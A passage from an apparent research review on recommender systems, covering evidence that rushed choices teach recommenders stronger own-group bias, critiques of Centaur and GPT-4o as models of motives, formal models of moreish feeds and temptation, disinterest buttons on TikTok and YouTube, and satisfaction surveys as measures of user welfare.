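| 1: 981 Americans | Rushed | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2: 753 white American men | Unrushed | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 2: 753 white American men | Rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

These figures come from the paper's regressions. Its text gives slightly higher leads of 1.4 and 3.1 points for people's choices in the first experiment. People chose about 18% of the films they saw, so three points is a sizeable advantage for a name unrelated to the film.

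The first experiment fits the theory. Rushing people increased their favouritism by 2.1 points, with a margin of error of about two points, and the recommender trained on their choices learned the stronger favouritism. This recommender would fail a removal test because, when ranking films for people with plenty of time, it would give own-group names nearly three times the lead they get from the recommender trained on unrushed choices.

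The second experiment is harder to interpret, because rushing didn't increase favouritism in people's choices, but the recommender trained on rushed choices still showed more of it. Agan and colleagues explain that individual choices are noisy and a recommender averages over similar cases, so a small group difference makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. That is true, but averaging also preserves differences that arose by chance. If own-group films happened to get a few extra picks from the 270 or so people in the rushed training sample, the recommender would apply that difference to everyone. The result would then look precise in a significance test on the rankings, because the test doesn't account for chance variation in the training sample. The second experiment shows that recommenders can magnify small differences, but it is weak evidence that rushing caused them.

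Rushed participants may also have used the names sensibly. A stranger who resembles you may share your taste in films, and a name takes less time to read than a review. Agan and colleagues reply that names should then matter to unrushed people as well, but someone with time to read the reviews needs the name less. Having people rate the films they chose after watching them would help show whether the names misled them.

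The time pressure was also mild. In the first experiment, rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and unrushed ones 5.7. Agan (2025), a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes a larger repeat with 3,200 white men. Half of the comparisons use a one-minute limit, because the researchers don't know how much time pressure makes choices automatic. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

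A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. All 757 participants, again white men, were rushed. Some saw the films in random order, and others in the order given by the recommender trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. That order put own-group films about eight places higher, roughly the same boost as films in the participant's favourite genre got. It raised the own-group lead in people's choices from 0.8 points, an increase of 3.5. Most of that increase probably reflects the usual advantage of being near the top, but a recommender retrained on the new choices could learn it as stronger favouritism.

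### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues also audited two working Facebook systems between March and October 2020. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people react to quickly and often. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people add less often and presumably with more thought. In a survey of 300 Americans, respondents described their friend choices as more deliberate than their News Feed behavior on all nine measures, but the overall difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations.

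Participants shared their screens on a video call and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feed. They rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person, from 1 to 7. An interviewer recorded the post's position and the poster's apparent race, or their religion in India, where the audit compared Hindus and Muslims. Many participants then went through 60 suggested friends in the same way. The table shows how many places higher items from a participant's own group ranked than other items the participant had rated the same.

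| System | Participants | Items | Own-group lead (places) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed, United States | 662 | 28,747 | 1.19 | ±0.41 |
| People You May Know, United States | 436 | 25,593 | −0.24 | ±0.43 |
| News Feed, India | 183 | 7,864 | 1.11 | ±0.78 |
| People You May Know, India | 172 | 10,880 | 0.15 | ±0.68 |

In the American News Feed, posts from the user's own group had a lead of one place, which was as much as a post gained from a rise of 0.7 standard deviations in how much the user wanted to see it. Own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked above other posts in the next quarter. Users gave own-group and other posts almost identical ratings overall. News Feed therefore ranked own-group posts higher for some reason that users' stated preferences didn't reflect.

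Automatic behaviour is one possible reason for the difference, but the two systems also differ in other ways. News Feed ranks posts by people the user already knows. If users comment more on posts by close friends, and close friends are more often of the same race, a feed that ranks close friends' posts higher will favour own-group posts even if users make no snap judgements about race. Agan and colleagues partly checked this explanation by separating out posts by family members, and own-group posts still had a lead of 1.16 places among the rest. They did not separate out posts by close friends who aren't relatives.

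The ratings also measured different things. People rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were. Someone may know a colleague well and have no wish to befriend them, so the comparison for friend suggestions doesn't hold preferences constant. This also weakens the researchers' argument that if people were hiding their prejudices, it should have affected both systems equally, since people have little reason to hide whether they recognise someone. Their better argument is that participants didn't know what the study was about. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess, nobody mentioned race.

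The absence of bias in People You May Know is also uncertain. When Agan and colleagues reweighted the American sample to match the national population, they estimated an own-group lead of 0.35 places for suggested friends, with a margin of error of 0.87. That range includes the lead they found in News Feed. In India, the two systems differ by about one place, which could be due to chance.

Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts people most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feeds and 59.9% of those they had recently reacted to or commented on. But own-group posts were also 60% of all posts by people in the audit, so the three percentages probably don't share a denominator. This makes the increase weaker evidence that the feed adds bias and users then add more.

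A cleaner test would compare two kinds of behaviour within one system. An engineer could train one version of a feed on quick reactions and another on comments, then see which ranks posts closer to users' stated preferences. Platforms have the data for this. In a later survey of 576 adults, Agan and colleagues found that people described some actions on the same platform as far more carefully considered than others.

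### Evidence from inside Centaur

The auditors could not look inside Facebook's systems. Researchers who can run a model themselves can change its inputs to see what its predictions depend on. They have done this most thoroughly with Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) accept that Centaur predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of those experiments. They object that it was never severely tested and lacks the basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. In *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the University of Bristol reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's in the team's tests.

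*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the broader objection that a model of this kind could fit data from any domain, including data that no human produced. The same is true of a click predictor, which would learn an automated account's click patterns as readily as a person's.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best and removed information that a participant would have needed. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. When they deleted everything except the keys that participants had pressed, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

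The J result is weaker evidence against Centaur than it sounds. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text showed the participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor should disregard the false instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it used some of the information missing from those conditions.

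Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more informative version of the test on fourteen smaller models trained in the same way. They kept the layout of the text and the history of choices but replaced the details of the options and outcomes with generic words. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and pushed them below chance. Models that relied only on choice history would not have dropped this far, so these models do use what the options are. The result doesn't show that they separate an option's value from a distortion in the choice. Oh and Gobet say the models are "not theories of cognition" and recommend them for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable.

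Centaur's developers have replied to their critics mainly through further work. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no answer by publication. Marcel Binz, the lead author, had earlier told BBC Science Focus, in *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, that one route to understanding cognition is to build models that "can artificially reproduce whatever is going on in the human mind". According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Binz and colleagues have since used Centaur as a target, refining a readable model of one task until it predicts almost as well as Centaur. This use avoids much of the criticism because it relies only on Centaur's predictions, and a reviewer can test the readable model's separate variables.

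### Mental states in GPT-4o

A recommender built on a general language model might inherit an understanding of people's motives. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for this understanding in November 2024. Their results apply to that model, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but their method is useful for testing any system.

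In the task, a character can take fruit from a nearby box or a basket 50 steps away. The character likes or dislikes apples and oranges and has beliefs, sometimes false, about what each container holds. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions best matched a model that combined desires, beliefs and the effort of walking. Judged on this task alone, GPT-4o appeared to reason coherently about mental states.

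Muchovej and colleagues then changed the story to one about a character who likes or dislikes action and romance and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every situation in the fruit story has an exact counterpart in this one, so a general model of motives should give matching answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two stories was only 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires, which are what a recommender most needs to infer. The model's predictions of actions were also often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred from those actions.

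Some of the mismatch could be reasonable. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible observer might expect more people to accept the walk. That could lower the correlation for actions without a failure to understand motives. It less easily explains a correlation as low as 0.18 for desires.

A reviewer can look for similar weaknesses in a sequential recommender, which predicts the next item from a user's ordered history. The reviewer can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the recommender's internal numbers as a longer list with only a few active entries at a time. Suppose one entry is active mainly for people who watch thrillers. If increasing it moves thrillers up the ranking, that would show that the recommender uses a feature for thrillers. But if the recommender learned that feature from late-night clicks, the feature may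 combine enjoyment with impulse. To pass the separation test, the recommender would also need an entry that tracks impulsive choices across genres, and reducing that entry should change tonight's predictions more than next week's.

### Biases that come from the recommender

A recommender's output can also look biased when its users are not. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this mathematically for recommenders based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer gives each past interaction a weight, called attention, and combines the weighted history to predict the next item. The paper identifies four ways this process can distort recommendations even when the model is trained correctly.

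Stronger signals about the order of events can shift attention towards recent ones. Suppose a viewer watched three documentaries and then a comedy. With equal weights, the documentaries get 75% of the attention. If each step back in time lowers an interaction's score by 1 before the model converts the scores into weights, the comedy gets 64%. The recommender now offers mostly comedies, and an analyst who studies only its output could conclude that the viewer has become impulsive.

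Transformers can also exaggerate differences in popularity. For example, if an item's exposure were proportional to the square of its share, a 55–45 split between two programmes would become 60–40, and retraining on the result would make it 69–31. A researcher could mistake this for herd behaviour among viewers.

The other two distortions come from gaps in the log. When the log leaves out an important cause of a choice, such as the viewer's mood, the model can put too much weight on a few past events. Someone who played cartoons for a visiting niece might be recommended cartoons for weeks. And when users increasingly accept AI suggestions and the platform retrains on those choices, recommendations can narrow, with niche items disappearing first. In the log, it would then look as if people's tastes had narrowed.

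Han and colleagues don't measure how large these effects are on a real platform. A team can measure them in its own system by training the recommender on simulated users who have no bias. Any bias that then appears in the recommendations must come from the recommender or the way the team trained it.

### When prediction may be enough

One could argue that a good enough predictor has to encode motives. Suppose a service knows how often viewers choose each of 1,000 films over every other, both for tonight and for next week. That is nearly a million percentages. If the viewers follow the β–δ model, 2,001 numbers can reproduce all of them: an immediate value and a later value for each film, plus a single β. A network too small to store a million percentages can only predict them well by finding a similar summary.

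The argument is plausible when the training data cover many conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary separates motives as a psychologist would. As with a single pair of films, any β between 0 and 1 fits these percentages if the films' values change to match. The network could also use a mixture of the variables that predicts equally well. If the log contains only choices for tonight, one number per film is enough to predict them, so the network may not represent impulse.

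Oh and Gobet's results also suggest that good predictions may not carry over to new experiments. All fourteen of their models beat the study's best untrained language model on the kinds of experiment they had learned from, but only three did on eighteen new experiments. Larger models transferred better, so it remains possible that scale will eventually produce something more general.

A more philosophical objection is that motives are partly a way of describing behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that an observer can describe any system, even a thermostat, as pursuing some goal given some beliefs, although the description may be trivial. Often several descriptions fit. They treat talk of goals and beliefs as a perspective that the observer can choose to take. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a recommender has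 found the user's one true motive, but we can still use the removal test to measure which description correctly predicts choices under new conditions.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can perform the same function through entirely different mechanisms. The mechanism makes no difference for some uses, such as forecasting server load, but internal variables matter when someone wants to make recommendations as if the bias were absent, or has to explain to a user why the system classified a choice as impulsive.

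### A protocol for reviewers

A reviewer needs access to the model, permission to run a small experiment, and a specific claim to test, such as "this recommender separates enjoyment from present bias".

1. **Write down the predictions first.** State which choices should change when the bias weakens, in which direction and by roughly how much. Include some choices that shouldn't change, such as the light comedy against the light thriller.
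2. **Train the system on simulated users.** Use one group with no bias and another with a known amount. If the recommender finds present bias in the unbiased group, correct that before going further.
3. **Look for separate variables.** Search for them using some users and genres, then check that they work for others. A variable for impulse that works only for comedy is probably a variable for comedy.
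4. **Change each variable in turn.** Compare the effects with the written predictions, and with the effects of random changes of the same size, since disturbing almost any part of a network will change its output somewhat.
5. **Weaken the bias for real users.** Randomly assign people to choose as usual, with more time or in advance. Use both methods, because extra time also lets people read more, and choosing in advance also means guessing a future mood. About 1,600 people in each group are enough to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose using algorithms as thought partners to help people reach considered judgements, but the recommender under review should play no part in collecting the answers that will be used to judge it.
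6. **Score the predicted change.** In the film example, the light film's share falls from 62% to 27%, a drop of 35 points. A recommender that forecasts 60% for next week has predicted 6% of the change, and one that forecasts 30% has predicted 91%. Compare the result with a forecast of no change and with a simple β–δ model.
7. **Change the surface details.** Reword the descriptions, alter the layout and repeat the test with another kind of product. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios significantly reduced the match between language models' ratings and people's, by an amount that varied between models.
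8. **Limit the approved uses to the tests passed.** A recommender that passes only the removal test can forecast choices under the changes the reviewer tried. One that passes all three is a reasonable candidate for recommending with the bias variable switched off. One that fails the removal test should be used only to predict behaviour on the existing display, and its scores shouldn't be described to anyone as what users want.

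## Choosing recommendations for a user with self-control problems

A recommender can leave people worse off even if its operator only wants to help them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this happens when the operator can observe only how long users stay on the platform. The platform makes the same mistake as the smart pantry, an example the three researchers later worked on.

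### A session in two phases

The model divides a user into a reflective self, whose judgement counts as the user's welfare, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen. The user moves through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers determine how the session goes:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self still wants more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
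- **q**, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p**, the moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to impulse and carries the user to the next one without a decision.

During the first phase, the reflective self wants to be on the platform. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The user therefore sees 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W.

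In the second phase, the user has had enough but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to impulse. One unwanted item follows with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p). Each is worth nothing to the reflective self and costs W in lost time. Expected utility S and expected session length T are therefore

$$S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

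If S would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform and both are zero.

If v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the first phase lasts five items and is worth 10, whatever the value of p.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Just above 10/11 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

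At p = 10/11, the ten unwanted items exactly cancel the benefit of the first phase. If a platform kept making its feed more moreish, sessions would grow from 5 items to almost 15, then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users. When only p changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

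### Why session length is ambiguous

Better content also makes sessions longer. If p is 0 and the platform finds content that raises q from 0.8 to 8/9, the average session grows from 5 items to 9 and utility rises from 10 to 18. If the new content raises p to 0.8 instead, sessions also grow to 9 items, but utility falls to 6. The two changes would look equally successful in an experiment that compared average session lengths.

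The full record of session lengths doesn't help either, because p and q affect it in the same way. With q = 0.75 and p = 0.5, the average session is 5 items long and utility is 7. Swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged but lowers utility to 1. A longer log won't solve this identification problem. The value v affects whether the user visits, but not how long a session lasts.

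### When the two goals agree

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when maximising session length picks the wrong content, that content is either more moreish than the best content for the user, or has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can happen even if the user never acts on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. A short tutorial with v = 5 and q = 0.5 takes two items on average and is worth 8. A drawn-out series with v = 2 and q = 0.8 takes five items on average but is worth only 5.

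If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all content has about the same value, maximising session length does little harm. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v is always within 0.1 of 3 and the best session lasts five items, the user loses at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10. On a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views may be the best one.

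The least moreish feed is not always the best either, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose v rises from 3 to 3 + p as the feed becomes more moreish. Utility then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 at p = 0.55, where sessions last about six items. Session length keeps rising beyond that point, so a platform that watched only session length would keep increasing p. At p of about 0.94, sessions last nearly 20 items and utility is back to zero.

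Engagement can also be a poor guide to utility for reasons unrelated to self-control. In the model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, and the platform has to learn which kind each person likes. Maximising engagement can greatly reduce users' utility. Starting with a mixture of popular and niche items does much better, and for a very patient platform it comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and utility.

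### Measuring how moreish a feed is

A survey can separate p from q. If users say they wanted to see five items but the log records nine, setting the four extra items equal to p/(1 − p) gives p = 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising these unwanted items, because a user who never visits sees none.

The platform can also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p, because a long session then usually means the user wanted to stay, and eventually falls if p is greater than q. If sessions get longer but fewer people visit, the extra length probably comes from impulse.

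Changing the design can also show how moreish a feed is. A suggested break works like an item with no value and no moreishness that leaves the user's interest intact. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a break of the same length. In the feed with p = 0.9, the average session falls from 14 items to about 10, and utility rises from 1 to about 5. In the feed with p = 0, utility falls from 10 to 9.4. A large drop in use after adding breaks therefore suggests that the feed is moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

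A page of thumbnails introduces another problem, because each extra option gives the reflective self a better choice but is also another chance to trigger impulse. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering it, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the number of options that maximises session length tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although they also construct a case where it is lower.

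Researchers disagree about whether the platform needs to ask users anything. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires, meaning what people want to want, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as introspection and discussion. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proves that in its two-system model, choices alone determine every parameter, and that an analyst can estimate the parameters by standard methods. But the result holds only if people choose as the model's five axioms describe, and it doesn't settle which system's preferences should count as the user's own.

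### Enrichment and temptation

Session length matters most in a feed, where one item follows another. On a service such as Netflix, people also choose between films, and the recommender has to decide which ones to offer. Anwar and colleagues give every film two values for each user: enrichment (e), which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation (t), which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest score

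$$c\,e + (1-c)\,t$$

where c is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The user also has an outside option, such as another app, a book or sleep.

Suppose c is 0.5, so the two values count equally.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Good drama | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Outside option | 2 | 10 | 6.0 |

If the service recommends the documentary, the user passes it over for the outside option and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends the drama, the user watches it and gets 6. The drama is therefore the right recommendation, although the documentary is more enriching. One of the researchers similarly passed over *Lawrence of Arabia*, their first Netflix DVD, and returned it unwatched after four months. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

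Extra recommendations can also harm the user. If the service adds a clip with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 13, the clip's score of 7 is higher than the drama's, so the user picks the clip and gets an enrichment of 1 instead of 6. In a standard model, an unwanted suggestion wastes only the time the user takes to ignore it.

The best choice depends on what the user would otherwise do. Suppose the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10, a temptation of 2 and a score of 6. Recommending the drama would then draw the user away from something better, so the service should recommend either the documentary, which the user will ignore, or nothing. A company that earns money from viewing has a financial reason not to do this.

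### The greedy rule

The service rarely knows which outside option a user has on a given evening. Anwar and colleagues therefore have it recommend the film with the highest expected enrichment,

$$P\,e + (1-P)\,o$$

where P is the chance that the user accepts the film and o is the average enrichment of the outside options. Suppose the tempting alternative in the table is available on some evenings, and on the others the user has only a dull one, with an enrichment of 2 and a score of 4. The user always accepts the drama, which gives 6. If the user accepts the documentary on half of the evenings, it gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5, so the drama is still better. If they accept it on 60% of evenings, it gives 6.2 and becomes the better recommendation.

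This rule is greedy, meaning that it considers only the current evening. Anwar and colleagues prove that planning ahead would do no better, even though a film in the model is no longer available once the user has watched it. Suppose the best plan began with the third film in the greedy order. If we move that film back to third place, the user gets the same films with the same probabilities in every run of evenings long enough to reach it. In shorter runs, a film with at least as high an expected enrichment takes its place.

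The proof assumes that the service knows everything except which outside option is available. It also treats a list of films as equivalent to the film with the highest choice score, because that is the only one on the list that the user might pick. A team that shows several films at once should therefore score the whole list, since the user could pick a tempting film in tenth place instead of the one the team most wants them to see.

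### Estimating the two values

Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment and temptation by combining choices with ratings. They assume that a rating mixes the same two values but gives enrichment more weight than a choice does, because people reflect more when they rate. If the weight on enrichment is 0.5 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, and the documentary has a choice score of 5.5 and a rating score of 7.25, then its enrichment must be 9 and its temptation 2.

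The weights are also unknown, and a wrong guess can change the recommendation. An analyst who assumes that ratings measure only enrichment will estimate it at 7.25 for the documentary and 6.25 for the drama, which shrinks the documentary's lead from 3 to 1. If the user accepts the documentary on 60% of evenings, this analyst will recommend the drama even though the documentary is better. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights at the same time as a short list of numbers for each user and each film, and test the method in simulations.

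The service also needs to know when users turned down everything it offered, and has to ask them how worthwhile their alternatives usually are. The formula assumes that an outside option's enrichment is independent of its choice score. This is doubtful, because enrichment is part of the score. The two can be unrelated only if more enriching alternatives are less tempting by just enough to cancel enrichment's effect on the score. If people are more likely to leave for something worthwhile, the formula will undervalue leaving.

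### Simulated users and MovieLens

Anwar and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 simulated users, who saw 15 of 250 items in each of 50 rounds and could always choose an outside option. They compared it with ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. The rule gave users the most enrichment, even when the platform had to estimate the values from past data.

Ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment when the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, because it kept people away from something worse. When the platform's items were less enriching and more tempting, ranking by clicks kept people from better things. A company can't tell from its own log which case applies, because the log stops when the user leaves.

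They then turned to MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The dataset holds 32 million ratings by about 201,000 users, but doesn't record which films the site recommended or which ones people chose, so the researchers invented the recommendations and choices. They treated each of 25 ratings per sampled user as one choice from a list that a ratings-based recommender would have produced at the time. Rating a film outside the sample counted as taking an outside option. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect enrichment alone.

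Finally, they fitted the model to these data, treated the fitted values as the truth and simulated 50 more rounds. Their rule again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks. The ratings came from real people, but the temptation values came from invented choices, and the simulated viewers followed the model exactly. The test shows that, with realistic ratings, the rule can help if people behave as the model assumes. It is not evidence that real people behave this way or that any real viewer would be better off.

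### Retraining a recommender as a user

If the platform keeps maximising engagement, users can try to change its recommendations by ignoring the tempting ones. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In this model, the user decides reflectively whether to accept each recommendation, but impulse determines how long they then stay.

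One example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 8 to this person and the singer's songs are worth 6, but they listen to the singer for twice as long. A service that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless this person accepts fewer than half of those recommendations.

Refusing the singer means getting nothing now and 8 in every later round, while accepting means getting 6 in every round. If the user multiplies each later round by a further factor γ, refusing is better when 8γ is greater than 6, so γ must be above 0.75. Shirali converts this factor into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds. If the better option is worth b and the tempting one a, the user has to look ahead more than

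$$\frac{b}{b-a}$$

rounds, which is 4 here. If the singer were worth 7.5, it would be 16. Users who don't look this far ahead accept everything, and the service goes on recommending the singer. The burden is therefore heaviest when the two options are nearly equal, which is also when the user loses least in each round.

The threshold applies only when other listeners' tastes make the singer the default. If enough users want calm music and are known to skip the singer, the service will recommend calm music from the start.

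In the model, a single refusal is enough to show that the user wants calm music, because only people who want calm music ever refuse the singer and the service has this information from the start. The horizon is therefore not the number of songs the user has to skip. Real services have to learn what a refusal means, so the model probably understates how much effort retraining takes.

Shirali's remedy is a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that only shows disinterest. With this signal, the user can accept almost half of the singer's songs and still make their wishes clear. If the effort of clicking is set at 0.5, the required horizon falls from 4 rounds to 2.75. Even an effortless click would leave it at 2.5, because the user still has to turn down half of the songs.

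### Disinterest buttons in practice

TikTok and YouTube have buttons of this kind. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel et al., 2026) tested TikTok's button with automated accounts that first watched every cooking video they were shown. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped everything and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". As the model predicts, the button worked better than skipping alone. But skipping 200 videos only halved the unwanted content, whereas in the model one refusal removes it.

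The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching their old topic, which was cooking, fitness or sports betting. In 11 of 15 runs, accounts that had only skipped videos soon saw significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. For accounts that had used "Not Interested", this happened in 5 of 15 runs. A recommender should respond when people change their minds, but if someone trying to give up betting videos watches them for one evening, that response could undo much of their progress. The accounts followed a single topic and signalled consistently, so real users may get different results.

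*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that YouTube's "Not interested" button removed an average of 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage, in data from August 2022. The button had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, where autoplay and impulse are likely to matter most. In the paper's survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the button existed. TikTok's version is also hard to find, since users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video.

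Even people who know about the "Not interested" button may have to use it repeatedly. One person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) finished a single long video and then had to use the button on related posts several times to undo its effect on their recommendations. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that asks people to reflect while they scroll and adjusts their feed. Its users felt significantly more in control than a comparison group. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those differences could be due to chance, and the tool didn't significantly reduce the content they wanted to avoid.

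### Where the models may fail

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each item's effect is independent of the ones before it and that using the platform doesn't change the user. But interest may fade over a long session, as *Learning to Suggest Breaks* assumes. In that model, people visit more often when the value they get from recommendations exceeds a natural rate of decay and less often when it falls below that rate, so a platform that wears out users' interest eventually loses them. Habit, by contrast, increases use. If months of use raise a person's p from 0.8 to 0.9, utility falls from 6 to 1 even though the content is the same, and a survey from the first week would not detect the harm.

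Kleinberg and colleagues' model also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and Shirali's assumes that it decides whether to accept each recommendation. Someone who opens the app out of habit, or taps on a notification without thinking, makes neither decision reflectively. Anwar and colleagues avoid this assumption by letting both motives influence every choice, but they assume that the user always weighs them in the same proportion. If c is lower at midnight than at noon, the service needs to estimate it separately for each time.

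There is some evidence that people do look ahead. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen (2024) surveyed participants after a laboratory experiment with a music player, and nearly half reported adapting their behaviour to shape later recommendations. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it. This makes any choice model harder to fit, because a recommender that treats every skip as dislike will misjudge these people's tastes.

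Foresight also requires users to judge their own self-control accurately. The user who goes cold turkey at p = 10/11 has correctly estimated what an average visit is worth. Suppose a naive user believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.95. They expect each visit to be worth 9, but they stay for 24 items and get −9. If they never learn from this, they keep coming back, and the platform sees no drop in visits to warn it. A platform can look for such users by asking people at the start of a session how long they plan to stay, then comparing their answers with the logged session lengths.

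## Measuring whether users are better off

A recommender built on a careful model of temptation can still fail to help people, because the model may be wrong about them. A platform can check whether it helps by running an A/B test, which gives the new ranking to a random group of users and compares them with users who keep the old one. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the platform still has to choose which outcomes to measure.

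Many teams treat how much people use a product as a measure of their satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) notes that people can click on a video without being satisfied by it, but presents a rise of about 7% in viewing time, in a test on a short-video platform, as proof of better recommendations. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for biased satisfaction labels, but includes watch time, views and likes among its measures of satisfaction. A feed that is harder to stop watching could improve all of these measures without making users more satisfied.

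### Asking about single videos

A short survey about one item is the most direct alternative. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), all at Meta, compared three questions. They asked users in 18 countries whether a video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question got 59,000 to 76,000 answers. The wording matters because someone trying to give up betting videos could truthfully say that a betting video matched their interests "a great deal" but wasn't worth their time.

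Few users answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports that the survey appears on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Suppose 70% of answers are "satisfied" and a new ranking raises this to 71%. Detecting the change reliably takes about 34,000 answers in each group, which requires at least 340 million views per group.

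People who answer may also differ from those who don't. If 80% of viewers are satisfied but dissatisfied viewers are three times as likely to respond, only 57% of the answers will be "satisfied". Bakhshi and colleagues group users by age, region and how much they use the platform, then give more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. This can't correct for differences in satisfaction between people who respond and people in the same group who don't.

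The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses videos that people skip immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues showed theirs at random, whether or not the user had skipped. People answer both surveys while their enjoyment of a clip is fresh and before any later effects, such as lost sleep. Answers also vary with mood. Random assignment balances out the moods people bring to the app, but not changes in mood that the ranking causes.

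### Regret, payment and return visits

Asking people about a whole session can reveal problems that asking about one video misses. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), people rated their regret after 1,445 social media sessions. Regret correlated only 0.20 with session length, but 0.48 with how far people felt they had exceeded their intended time. A platform might therefore reduce regret by helping people stop when they planned to, even if average use hardly changes. However, the stronger correlation is between two self-reports, and a bad mood could raise both.

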